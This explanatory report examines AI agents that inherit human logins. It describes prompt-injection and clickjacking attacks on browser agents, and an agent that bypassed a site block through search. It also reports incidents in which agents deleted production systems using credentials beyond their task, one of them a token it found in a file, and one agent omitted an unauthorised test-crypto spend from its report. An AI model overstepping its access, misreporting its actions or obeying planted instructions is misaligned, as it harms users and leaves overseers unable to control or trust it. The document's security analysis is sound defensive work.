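To test this, the researchers made ten kinds of pages that hold private data, including email, banking and personnel records. They also imitated five services where other people can post or create content, such as Reddit and Google Forms. The agent did an ordinary task on a private page, then another on an imitation page where the researchers had planted an instruction to reveal the private data. They counted a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data requested in the instruction.

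BrowserOS, an open-source browser, broke the policy in 3% to 100% of runs with the GPT-5.4 model, depending on the pair of pages. ChatGPT Atlas did so in 99 of 150 runs. Atlas ran only three times on each pair, so its total is more informative than its result for any one pair.

Without a planted instruction, visiting the two pages in turn caused no violations. The researchers then embedded the private page inside the other one and asked BrowserOS to write a summary of everything it could see into a text box. Even with no attacker involved, it copied private data into the box every time.

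The count of the clerk's 40 effects covers each service separately, so it leaves out transfers of this kind. The list includes "read the bank balance" and "reply to a supplier" but not "tell a supplier the bank balance", which the agent can do by combining the two.

### Seeing a screen discloses what is on it

An agent can disclose information before it clicks anything, because the screenshots sent to the model also show private details the task doesn't need. *CAPED* (2026) calls this "incidental visual privacy exposure". A programming interface could return only the invoice messages, but a web page shows whatever its designers thought a person would want to see.

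In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured what someone with access to a phone agent's screenshots could learn. They created 50 synthetic users, placed 2,960 private details in screenshots from 16 apps, and had models look for them. The models extracted directly visible details with a success rate of up to 82.5%. They could also combine clues from several screens into a profile of the user, succeeding about 70% of the time. The experiment is not evidence that any provider does this.

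Loading a page is therefore enough for the clerk's agent to use some of the access its task doesn't require. Telling the model to ignore other people's messages doesn't help, because it has already received them.

### The agent chooses its path while running

To narrow the login, a company has to know what the task needs, which is hard to settle in advance. An ordinary program's code determines what it can do. Meng and colleagues note that a browser agent has no such code for the task; the user describes the task in words, and the model works out the steps as it goes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that this flexibility is what makes an agent valuable, and that it tempts developers to provide a wide range of tools and credentials at the start.

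A person's login also makes simple prohibitions easy to get around. Meng and colleagues blocked an agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, a discussion site, but the agent searched for it on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result. NIST warns that agents may try several paths to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected.

Suppose an invoice cites a purchase order that the clerk's agent can't find. The agent could search the rest of the mailbox, write to the supplier or create the missing order, but none of these is among the five effects. The list stays at five only if the company decides that the agent should stop and leave the invoice to the clerk. N therefore depends partly on how the company wants the agent to work, and a company that wants the agent to resolve such problems alone will have to accept a longer list.

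### Over-delegation and missing provenance

A 2025 systematisation by Jones and colleagues at Microsoft describes seven classes of risk in computer-using agents, including "identity ambiguity and over-delegation". Over-delegation happens when an agent goes beyond what the user meant to automate, for instance because it does not have to obtain authority again. Memory or a long session may also carry permission from one task into the next, which they call "delegation drift". Identity ambiguity happens when the agent's actions are confused with the user's because there is no reliable record of where an action came from.

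They used red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They assumed that the agent worked in a user's logged-in session, with saved cookies, no new login between tasks and no fine-grained limits on what the user had delegated. They also assumed that the attacker could put content on web pages and in files but couldn't alter the model or the platform. They carried out three detailed attacks on OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, and reproduced the same kinds of weakness in other agents inside Microsoft.

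Only one of the three attacks involves over-delegation. The researchers made a page with a button labelled "Enter the blog" and aligned it with a hidden form from another site, which triggered a simulated payment when submitted. When they asked the agent to enter the blog and summarise the latest post, its click on the button submitted the form in the user's session. Nothing in the logs showed that an agent had made the click.

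This shows that a single click can use authority unrelated to the task, and that the record may not reveal it afterwards. Jones and colleagues report no success rate, so the attack doesn't show how often this would happen. They also report no separate test of delegation drift, so that part of the risk is supported only by argument. Hidden buttons can fool people too, which makes the attack better evidence against broad sessions than for the claim that agents are easier to trick. OpenAI has since added protections to Operator, but blocking this trick wouldn't reduce what a logged-in session permits.

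### Can the agent do no more than its user?

Perplexity, the company behind the Comet browser, has argued that a broad login matters little because an agent in the user's session can do only what the user could do anyway. Its post, which Sneos (2025) reproduces, said that a user's AI assistant "has exactly the same permissions you have" and acts solely on the user's behalf.

The login does permit the same 40 effects whether the clerk or the agent uses it. But the clerk's job presumably needs most of them, while the invoice task needs only five, so the login gives the agent far more excess authority than it gives the clerk. The reply also depends on the agent being as unlikely as the clerk to misuse that excess.

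Speed is one reason a person's login may be too broad for an agent. NIST expects the speed, scale and capacity of agents to far exceed those of people. An agent that needs a new screenshot after each click may be slower than a practised clerk, but it can work through the night, several copies can run at once, and an agent that writes scripts can repeat an action in a loop. A clerk who misunderstood an instruction about supplier records might notice the mistake after the third record, but a script could change them all before anyone looked.

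The agent is also more exposed to hostile text. A clerk who found a request for a password in an invoice would probably be suspicious, but a model might follow it. Some of this text is invisible to people. Borah mentions white text on a white background and comments in a page's code, both of which can reach an agent that reads the page as text.

Direct comparisons of people and agents are less clear. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested both on dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into things they didn't intend, such as buying an extra that the shop has already ticked. On 600 generated tasks, the patterns worked on agents in 60% to 79% of attempts and on people in 31%. The researchers had used an agent's results to make these patterns harder, which may have put agents at a disadvantage. But the gap was still large on 100 tasks from real websites, where the patterns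 worked on agents in 55% to 71% of attempts and on people in 33%.

*SusBench* (2025), by contrast, compared five agents with 29 people and found that the two groups avoided dark patterns about equally well. Both studies date from 2025, so they are weak evidence of how today's models would do. They also test tricks designed for people. An instruction aimed at the model is a different problem, because a person would have no reason to obey it.

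Finally, a clerk works under social checks. Colleagues notice odd behaviour, and a clerk who misuses an account may lose the job. Parkinson and colleagues found that earlier schemes for rationing access relied on people wanting to avoid an audit, and note that an agent has "no fear of audit". People do steal, while agents have no use for the money. But companies have had a long time to build controls around dishonest or careless employees, and many of those controls depend on a second person.

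A company may have one employee enter a supplier's new bank details and another approve them. *AI Security Priorities* warns that splitting an action and its review between two AI agents gives a weaker guarantee than splitting them between two people. If the clerk's agent enters the details and a manager's agent checks them against the same invoice, one sentence hidden in the invoice could mislead both.

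## What has gone wrong when agents used inherited permissions?

Inherited permissions are access that somebody set up for a person or for another job, and an agent then uses. At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, a second person normally has to approve an engineer's changes to a live system. In December 2025, engineers let an AI agent with inherited permissions make such changes without that approval, and a service went down for 13 hours, according to employees who spoke to the Financial Times. In April 2026, a coding agent with inherited permissions deleted a small software company's main database. In a third case, from spring 2026, another program could use a browser agent's inherited permissions.

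### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

Rosner-Uddin (2026), in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, reported that an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, began after engineers let Kiro make certain changes. Kiro is Amazon's own coding agent, and it can carry out changes as well as suggest them. Four people familiar with the matter said it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which means removing the running system and rebuilding it.

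Employees told Rosner-Uddin that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of whoever operated them and gave them the same permissions. An Amazon spokesperson told the technology news site The Stack that the engineer was using "a role with broader permissions than expected", so Kiro received all of that role's permissions regardless of the task. Configuring the role correctly would have removed the permissions Amazon hadn't intended, but Kiro would still have received all the others.

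It is harder to say what access the task needed, because neither Amazon nor the Financial Times has described the task in detail. A senior employee said only that the engineers let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Rebuilding an environment can be a reasonable way to fix it, so the task may have needed some permission to delete things. It is less clear why it would have needed permission to delete a system that customers were using, with nobody else reviewing the change first.

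The harm was small by AWS standards. Amazon said publicly that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer got in touch about it. An unrelated AWS outage two months earlier had lasted 15 hours and taken many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT.

Amazon disputed the cause, blaming "misconfigured access controls" rather than AI. It called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. The employees thought the outage was a foreseeable result of leaving an agent to work alone. But both sides described a failure of access control. The employees said the agent had its operator's full permissions and no second person checked the change, and Amazon said those permissions were wider than they should have been.

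The remaining disagreement is about whether it matters that an agent made the choice. Amazon is right that the role would have let a person delete the environment too, but its explanation doesn't address whether an engineer would have chosen to. It also doesn't account for Kiro's confirmation prompt. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and an overly broad role wouldn't switch that prompt off. Either someone had changed the setting or someone approved the deletion, and Amazon hasn't said which.

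The two sides also disagree about a second incident, an earlier disruption that employees said involved Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon first told the Financial Times that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These replies are compatible if the second incident hit an internal system, but Amazon has not published enough to show whether it did.

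Afterwards, Amazon introduced additional staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production (live) systems. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* observes that these measures fit awkwardly with the claim that the problem was simply user error. They fit the access explanation rather well. The Stack noted, however, that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. Peer review also doesn't narrow the agent's permissions by itself, so once a colleague has approved the access, the agent may still be able to do everything the engineer can.

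### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what happened on Friday, April 24, 2026. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

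The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which is roughly a disk in the cloud. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. It then sent a single request to Railway's programming interface, which deleted the live production database that PocketOS's customers relied on. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

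PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where its services appear. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, confirms that the token covered everything in the account. The agent's job involved neither domains nor production, so it needed none of this access. Nobody had given the agent the token, so a list of the credentials PocketOS gave it would not have included this one. But the agent could read the file where the token was stored, and a bearer token works for whoever holds it.

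The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the data after Crane wrote this account, and Abdelwahab states that PocketOS got everything back. The weekend was still lost, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

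Crane and Railway agree about the command and the token's power, but they differ on other points:

| Question | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have been narrower? | No, every Railway token had full power | Yes, Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment |
| What happened to the backups? | Railway stored them in the volume, so they went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups elsewhere |
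| Why did the token have so much power? | Railway gave no warning when PocketOS created it | The process did not make the right choice obvious |

Each is partly right on the first point. Narrower tokens existed, but the project and environment tokens that Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, not which operations it can perform. If PocketOS's domains and database were in the same project and environment, which neither account specifies, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the database. Railway offered finer permissions through OAuth, the standard for granting an outside app limited access to an account, but it designed that option for third-party apps. The job needed a token that could only change domains.

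The recovery supports Railway's account of the backups. But Crane quotes a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so a customer had good reason to think they were gone.

Crane also published what he called the agent's confession. When he asked why it had deleted the volume, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken its rules. In *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, The Verge advised readers to be skeptical of such self-reported details. In *Bad Vibes*, Alvim (2026) argued that an agent cannot confess to anything and that Crane was trying to shift responsibility for his company's decisions.

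Caution about the confession is justified, because a model asked about its past behaviour produces new text, which may not match what led to the action. But Railway separately confirmed the token, the command and the deletion, so the case doesn't depend on the confession. The confession is more useful for a rule that the agent quoted from its instructions. The rule prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, it did not cover storage volumes. A list of forbidden file names would have failed in much the same way with Hardy's compiler. Crane drew the broader lesson that instructions to a model are advice and that enforcement has to happen elsewhere.

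An earlier case suggests that much of the danger in the PocketOS deletion did not come from using an agent. On April 13, eleven days before that deletion, another Railway customer used the same command to delete the wrong volume and lost production data. The customer, antjanlaban, writes "I deleted" in the forum post *Postgress volume lost* (2026) and mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that deletions through the programming interface were immediate and permanent. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway's website for managing an account, had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

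This gives some support to Amazon's argument that a person can make the same mistake with the same permissions. But the earlier customer meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, while nobody at PocketOS had meant to delete anything.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour window to its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab promised to review how customers choose a token's access, but announced no new limits on what existing tokens could do. Railway's main fix therefore made mistakes easier to reverse but did not narrow access. A small side effect is that deleted volumes can still appear on the list. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes seeing one there, concluding that the deletion had failed, and running it again. An agent could easily make the same mistake.

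### ClaudeBleed

ClaudeBleed, which became public in May 2026, was a flaw in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. It let another program use the access Claude gets from the user's logins.

The cybersecurity firm LayerX found that a second extension in the same browser could send instructions to Claude. Chrome extensions normally have to declare the permissions they want, but the second extension needed none to do this. Claude's extension accepted the messages based on where they seemed to come from, without checking which program had sent them. The second extension could therefore use Claude to open the user's mail and files, which it could not open by itself.

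In LayerX's demonstrations, Claude shared a private Google Drive file with an outsider, sent an email, and took source code from a private repository. LayerX describes no attack on real users. An attacker would first have to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser, though LayerX argues that an extension requesting no permissions would probably pass review and attract little attention.

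LayerX reported the flaw on April 27. Anthropic replied the next day that it already had a report of the same issue and that an upcoming release would remove the faulty part of the extension. LayerX said the new version, released on May 6, added approval steps for sensitive actions but left the faulty part in place, and that its researchers could still get around the new steps. Anthropic's reply came before that version, so it doesn't address whether the repair was complete. LayerX's findings may not apply to later versions.

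LayerX rightly calls Claude a confused deputy in this case. The instruction arrived through a channel that the extension already trusted, unlike a prompt injection hidden in an invoice. Training a model to be suspicious of text on web pages would probably help less here, because the instruction didn't look like text from an untrusted page.

Narrower access would have limited what the wrong program could reach, although the extension would still have accepted its instructions. In a separate browser profile without the bank login, a malicious extension could have read the accounts clerk's mail but not opened the bank portal. LayerX recommends verifying who sends each message, which would address the cause, and tying every approval to one specific action, which would make a forged approval less useful.

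### What carries over from commands to screens

None of these three cases shows a screen-operating agent causing harm in somebody's live account. Kiro and the Cursor agent worked mainly through commands rather than screens, so neither incident is direct evidence about computer-using agents. ClaudeBleed did involve an agent that clicks through web pages, but its known effects occurred only in demonstrations.

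The basic permission problem does carry over. Railway checked whether the token permitted the deletion, but couldn't know that its owner had wanted it only for domains. A website makes the same sort of check when it receives a session cookie. Other agents could also repeat this agent's mistake, which was to remove an obstacle in an ordinary job by using a permission that happened to be available. For example, the clerk's agent might find that the name on an invoice doesn't quite match the supplier's record in the accounting application. Because the clerk's role includes correcting supplier records, the agent could change the record to match the invoice and continue, and nothing in the application would stop it.

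An agent that can only see the screen and click is less likely to repeat the search for a token, because it cannot go through the files on a disk unless someone has also given it a file manager or a command line. It could still come across a password in an email, or an open tab logged in to an account with broad permissions.

At Railway, the dashboard was safer than the programming interface. If the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume through the dashboard, Railway would have queued the deletion for 48 hours and emailed a link for restoring the data. The dashboard's designers had allowed for people making mistakes, while the programming interface carried out commands immediately because automated scripts relied on that. Websites often have similar protections, such as a recycle bin or a second confirmation page, and an agent that works through the screen benefits from some of them.

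An agent doesn't get the benefit of all these safeguards, because it can click through a confirmation page as easily as any other page. Only the delay is reliable, and only if a person reads the warning email in time. If the clerk's agent also managed the mailbox, it might file the warning away before the clerk saw it. Many actions also take effect without a delay, including sending a message and making some bank payments.

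The most obvious fix at Railway would have been for PocketOS to replace its token with a narrower type that Railway already offered. That fix is also harder to apply to an agent that works through a screen, because websites seldom offer narrower logins.

### Agents in bank accounts

Reports from autumn 2026 come closer to documenting a harmful incident on a live website, but none does so. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that major US banks were finding third-party agents inside customers' accounts. The customers had generally allowed this and handed over their own logins, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some agents appeared to be taking actions their users had not asked for.

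An agent that uses a customer's bank login can often move money, which many tasks don't require. An agent that summarises a month's spending only needs to read the account, and most banks have authorised read-only access for outside software or are moving towards it. Several banks, including JPMorgan and Bank of America, have restricted agents that use the customer's login.

The evidence is thin, however. Mills's sources are mostly anonymous, and the article describes no particular customer, transaction or loss. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents" on its platforms. The article also doesn't establish how the agents operated the accounts, so some may not have operated them through the screen. At most, it supports the claims that agents are using full customer logins at real banks and that people inside those banks are worried about it.

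One reason the reports are vague is that many banks, according to Mills's sources, can't tell whether an agent's activity reflects the customer's wishes. Suppose a customer tells an agent to pay the bills and it pays one that the customer had meant to dispute. The bank sees a valid login and a normal payment. Only the customer can recognize the mistake, and may not notice it for weeks.

An agent's own report may not reveal what it did. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. It isn't clear that this agent worked through a screen, so the case can't be counted as a computer-use incident. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, wrote an elaborate confession. That difference is a good reason to rely on records that the agent doesn't write.

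### How often does this happen?

We can't tell from these incidents how often inherited permissions lead to harm, because they became public for reasons that have little to do with frequency. AWS employees talked to a newspaper, an angry founder wrote a long post, and a security firm published its research. An agent that uses a broad login and does nothing wrong goes unreported. An agent that changes the wrong record in a small company's accounts probably goes unreported too, if nobody notices or the owner changes it back.

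A longer list of incidents wouldn't show how often agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from a company that sells data security, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker, enough to show that such accidents are more than a curiosity. But 188 accidents in 10,000 tasks would be a rate of almost 2%, while the same number in a billion tasks would be less than one in five million. To estimate the rate, we would need to know the number of tasks and have some idea of how many accidents went unreported. Amazon's statement that it has seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools has the same weakness, because Amazon published no figures with it.

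Even the number of incidents attributed to AI depends on who classifies them. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over later outages at Amazon. Internal documents had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but according to CNBC, someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon has said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far.

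A proper estimate would compare the number of harmful effects from similar tasks done with broad and narrow access. The companies that run the agents know how many tasks the agents complete, but often don't know whether a change in a customer's account was a mistake. The services where the changes happen could investigate complaints, but they would first need to know which sessions belonged to agents, and many of the banks in Mills's report can't yet tell.

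## Should the agent have an identity of its own?

Many banks can't tell a customer's agent from the customer because both use the same login. If the agent had its own identity, the bank could record actions under the agent's name, give it fewer permissions, or shut it out without locking out the customer. A company can often create a separate account for each agent it runs, but consumers rarely have that option.

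### The older argument against sharing a password

People lent their logins to software long before AI agents existed. Hardt (2012) begins the OAuth standard, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, with the problems that arise when the owner of an account gives an outside app a password:

- The app has to store the password, typically in readable form.
- The service has to support passwords, despite their weaknesses.
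- The app gets overly broad access, and the owner can't limit it to part of the account or to a period of time.
- The owner can't cut off one app without changing the password, which cuts off all of them.
- Anyone who breaks into one of the apps gets the password and all the data it protects.

OAuth gives the app its own credential. In the photo-printing example, the customer approves the request after logging in to a server that the photo site trusts. The server then issues a token to the printing service, which never sees the customer's password.

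A credential broker would solve the storage problem and most of the theft problem for the clerk's invoice agent. But the agent would still be logged in to the accounting application as the clerk, and the company could only shut it out by ending that session.

In an August 2026 post, NIST calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" but notes that people now commonly give agents their personal and work logins. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures suggesting that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as principals in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys and the rest let them inherit people's credentials.

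### Impersonation and delegation

An agent can use a person's authority either under its own identity or as if it were that person. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard for trading one token for another, calls the first delegation and the second impersonation. Under delegation, the agent keeps a separate identity, and the service can identify it as acting for the user. Under impersonation, the agent has the user's rights within some context and the service can't distinguish it from the user, as happens when an agent borrows the user's session.

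The clerk's accounting application has no programming interface, but suppose for a moment that it did. The company's authorisation server, which checks who is asking for access and issues tokens, could give the agent a token with these contents:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "sub": "clerk@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent@company.example" },
  "aud": "https://accounting.example",
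  "scope": "suppliers:search orders:view invoices:draft",
  "exp": 1796637600
}
```

| Field | Meaning in this token |
|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The company's authorisation server issued it |
| sub (subject) | The authority belongs to the clerk |
| act (actor) | The invoice agent is using that authority |
| aud (audience) | The token is for the accounting application only |
| scope | The agent may search suppliers, view purchase orders and create draft invoices |
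| exp (expiry) | The token stops working at 10:00 UTC on December 7, 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970 |

The scope covers the three effects the task needs in the accounting application and excludes the other 15 that the clerk's login permits. If a malicious invoice led the agent to try to change a supplier's bank details, the application would refuse the request.

To get this token, the agent's program sends the authorisation server one token representing the clerk and another representing the agent. The clerk's token can include a "may_act" field, which names who may act for the clerk. The server checks both tokens, applies the company's policy and issues the combined token. If the program sends only the clerk's token, delegation is impossible, and the new token has no "act" field and identifies only the clerk to the application.

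The "act" field records who acted, while the scope and expiry restrict what the agent can do, so leaving out "act" would not widen the agent's access. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues note that a system can limit impersonation by scope or time, or even to a single use. A company could therefore adopt delegation, get much better logs, and still issue tokens that allow far too much.

There is also no single way to write the two names. One pattern in AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, a guide for its cloud customers, puts the agent in "sub" and the user in a custom field called "onBehalfOf". An application that logged only "sub" would record the agent under that pattern and the clerk under the token exchange standard. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual proposal for a new standard, notes that existing specifications define the "act"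 field but no consistent way to use it across different kinds of token.

### Four models of agent identity

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes four models for giving an agent an identity. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards.

A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. In an **enhanced service account**, the company adds details about the agent, such as its model, provider and version. South considers this the most likely choice for companies in the near term. The invoice agent would appear in the company's directory alongside other programs, such as the one that makes backups.

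A **delegated user sub-identity** is derived from a user's session, as in the token above. It has its own name but depends on the clerk's authority. It suits an agent that works while the clerk is signed in better than one that runs overnight.

Under **federated trust**, organisations accept identities that other organisations issue, without one central issuer. If a supplier's agent delivered invoices directly, the clerk's company could check a certificate from an authority that both companies trust.

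An agent with a **sovereign and portable identity** has a globally unique identifier and its own cryptographic keys, so it can prove its identity to anyone directly. This would suit agents that deal with strangers across the internet. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a copy of a model can run many instances of it, so nobody can guarantee that only one instance uses an identity unless the identity is tied to particular hardware.

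A company can combine these models. A service account is probably enough for an agent that works in one mailbox and one accounting application. Federation or portable identity would add work without solving a problem the clerk has.

In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why we want to identify agents. The clerk's company would want to find out what caused a bad entry and prevent another, and an account name is only part of what it needs for that. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running process, and the authority a person has delegated. The company could change the model or rewrite the agent's instructions without changing the name "invoice-agent", and either change could explain a sudden run of mistakes. A useful record would therefore include the versions of both the model and the instructions.

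Better identification also creates more data about people. South warns that the records needed to hold an agent accountable could be used to track its user across services. The clerk's employer presumably already sees what the clerk does in the accounting application, but a person whose agent books doctors' appointments and checks bank statements has more privacy to lose. An agent might instead prove that it has permission without revealing whose agent it is. Cryptographic methods for this exist, but South considers fitting them into current identity standards a significant challenge.

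### Passing on less authority than the agent has

An agent may give part of its job to another agent. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to match supplier names. The second agent needs permission to search suppliers but not to create drafts. South calls this narrowing of permissions at each step "scope attenuation".

One way to do this is to exchange the invoice agent's token at the authorisation server for one that allows only supplier searches. The company keeps control of the rules in one place, but each exchange takes time. Macaroons and Biscuits are token formats that let whoever holds a token add restrictions to it without contacting the issuer. They follow the same idea as the capabilities that Hardy preferred.

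Token exchange can record the whole chain of agents by nesting one "act" field inside another, with the current agent in the outermost field. The accounting application should base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current agent, because the standard treats earlier agents as informational. The chain helps an investigator afterwards but doesn't restrict the second agent. Whether the new token is narrower depends on what the program requests and what the authorisation server allows.

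A program that requests several scopes at several services in one token can get more access than intended, because the request covers every scope at every service. If a mail service and an invoicing service used the same scope names, a token meant for reading mail and drafting invoices could also let the agent draft mail. Separate tokens for the two services would avoid this.

### Revocation

Taking authority back is harder than granting it. The token exchange standard doesn't tightly link the new token to the one it came from, so if the company cancelled the clerk's token at 9:10, the agent's token might still work until 10:00. A company can build a system that cancels both, but the standard doesn't guarantee this.

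Tokens that agents can narrow without contacting the issuer make this worse. The invoice agent might give a restricted copy to a second agent, which gives another copy to a third agent, and the authorisation server would have no record of these copies. South calls revocation in these designs "largely unsolved".

Some newer protocols would help, but only if the application supports them. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets services notify each other almost immediately of security events, including withdrawn access. OpenID Provider Commands lets a company's login server send an application a command to end a particular account's sessions.

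South also recommends limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because an agent can do a great deal before a token expires. If the clerk expects about 20 invoices, a token limited to 30 drafts would stop a runaway agent even if nobody had noticed the problem. A count is much less useful against rare but serious actions, because one change to a supplier's bank details could misdirect a large payment.

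### A web page accepts a login

The clerk's accounting application has only web pages, so the agent can't use the token in the example. Users log in with a username and password or through the company's login server, and either way the session belongs to one account. The application has nowhere to enter "the invoice agent, acting for the clerk", and its log probably has no place for a second name.

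South says agents that work through the screen effectively impersonate their users and bypass the controls companies have built into programming interfaces. The paper mostly excludes these agents, discussing them only as an advanced problem. Much of the standards work on agent identity therefore doesn't apply directly to the clerk's agent. Some proposals let an agent sign its requests to public websites, but a signature only identifies the software and doesn't give it a limited role in somebody's account.

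The practical substitute is a separate named account. For example, an administrator creates an account called "Invoice agent" in the accounting application and gives it a role. A credential broker fills in the login. The application's log then shows which entries came from the agent, and if something goes wrong, the administrator can disable that account while the clerk keeps working.

How much access this removes depends on the roles available. A fresh browser without the clerk's sessions would remove all ten surplus effects at the bank. If the accounting application allows custom roles, the administrator could also remove the 15 there. But if the only suitable role is the standard one for accounts clerks, all 15 remain. The agent could still change a supplier's bank details, though the log would at least attribute the change to the agent.

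A separate account falls short of delegation because it identifies the agent to the application but not the person the agent is working for. If three clerks used the same agent, the application's log couldn't show whose task had produced a particular draft. The company would have to record that elsewhere, such as in the agent's own log or in a notes field on the draft.

South suggests a gateway for older systems that don't recognise agents. The gateway receives a token that names both the user and the agent, and swaps it for the simple credential the older system accepts. A company could adapt this idea to a web application by having its credential broker record which clerk started each run before filling in the agent's login. The application's log still wouldn't contain the full record, but the company could easily match the two if both recorded the time.

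### What a separate account costs

Many business applications charge for each user, so the company may have to buy another licence for an agent that works ten minutes a day. The licence is easy to justify if the agent saves a clerk several hours a week, but harder to justify for a small job in an expensive application.

The account may also need a second factor, which is awkward for any agent that works unattended. If the administrator exempts the account, a stolen password becomes much more useful to an attacker. Allowing logins only from the agent's machine would reduce that risk, if the application supports it.

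Terms of service can be another obstacle, since they may allow accounts only for people or prohibit automated use. Naming an account "Invoice agent" would make a violation easier to notice, which gives companies a reason to disguise the agent as an employee. Asking the vendor first would be better, because disguising the agent would lose much of the benefit of giving it a separate account.

To save money, a company might let several agents share an account. AWS advises against this because it makes it harder to attribute an action to a particular agent. Sharing also gives each agent permissions it doesn't need. If one agent drafts invoices and another corrects supplier records, their account has to allow both, so a malicious invoice could lead the first agent to change supplier records.

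Giving the agent its own account can also let people get around their own limits. Suppose the agent can view every department's purchase orders, and a trainee who may see only one department's orders asks it for an order from another department. The agent becomes a confused deputy, even though nobody has hidden an instruction in an invoice. Microsoft tells developers not to use a program's identity to bypass the user's permissions, and South recommends keeping an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will receive its output. In the clerk's case, that means restricting who can give the agent tasks as well as what its account can do.

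Finally, an agent's own account can outlive its purpose because it stays open until someone closes it. If the agent instead borrows access from a clerk's account, closing that account when the clerk leaves the company should also end the agent's access. South distinguishes revocation, which ends the agent's current access, from deprovisioning, which permanently removes its identity and everything attached to it. An agent whose access has only been revoked may still have registrations that someone could reactivate.

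Companies can automate account removal with SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across services. South describes an experimental extension that would give agents their own type of record, with owners and group memberships. An old accounting application may not support SCIM, so an administrator would have to remember to delete the account by hand. In a large company, administrators are unlikely to remember every account. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity.

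### NIST's position and project

NIST wants organisations to treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, and to bind these to the user or system that operates the agent. A nameless account that any employee could use would not meet that standard. NIST also warns against running an agent under a person's local user account, because the agent then impersonates that person and gets broad access. Running the agent in the clerk's everyday browser creates the same two problems.

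For agents that call programming interfaces, NIST considers many of the necessary standards ready. It points to OAuth and to SPIFFE, which gives running programs identities that they can prove cryptographically. It also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires a program to prove that it holds a matching private key before it can use a token. The PocketOS agent could not have used a token tied to another program's key unless that key was in the same file as the token. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

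NIST's work specifically on agents is less advanced. In a February concept paper, NIST (2026) asked how organisations use agents and how to identify, authorise and audit them, and invited comments until April 2. It received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract for a November talk (Galluzzo, 2026). In October, NIST followed its August post with another, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

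NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which demonstrates security practices with companies, would run the project. Galluzzo calls it planned, but in mid-November NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still described a "potential" project and asked for comments on its scope. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the page now uses for AI.) NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but not yet a demonstrated design that companies could copy.

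### Agent identities at AWS and Microsoft

AWS distinguishes identity separation from permission separation, two decisions that companies often treat as one. Identity separation means that the agent has its own identity. Permission separation means that this identity has only the permissions its tasks need and never inherits a person's. An agent called "agent-role-invoices" with a copy of an engineer's permissions would have identity separation but not permission separation.

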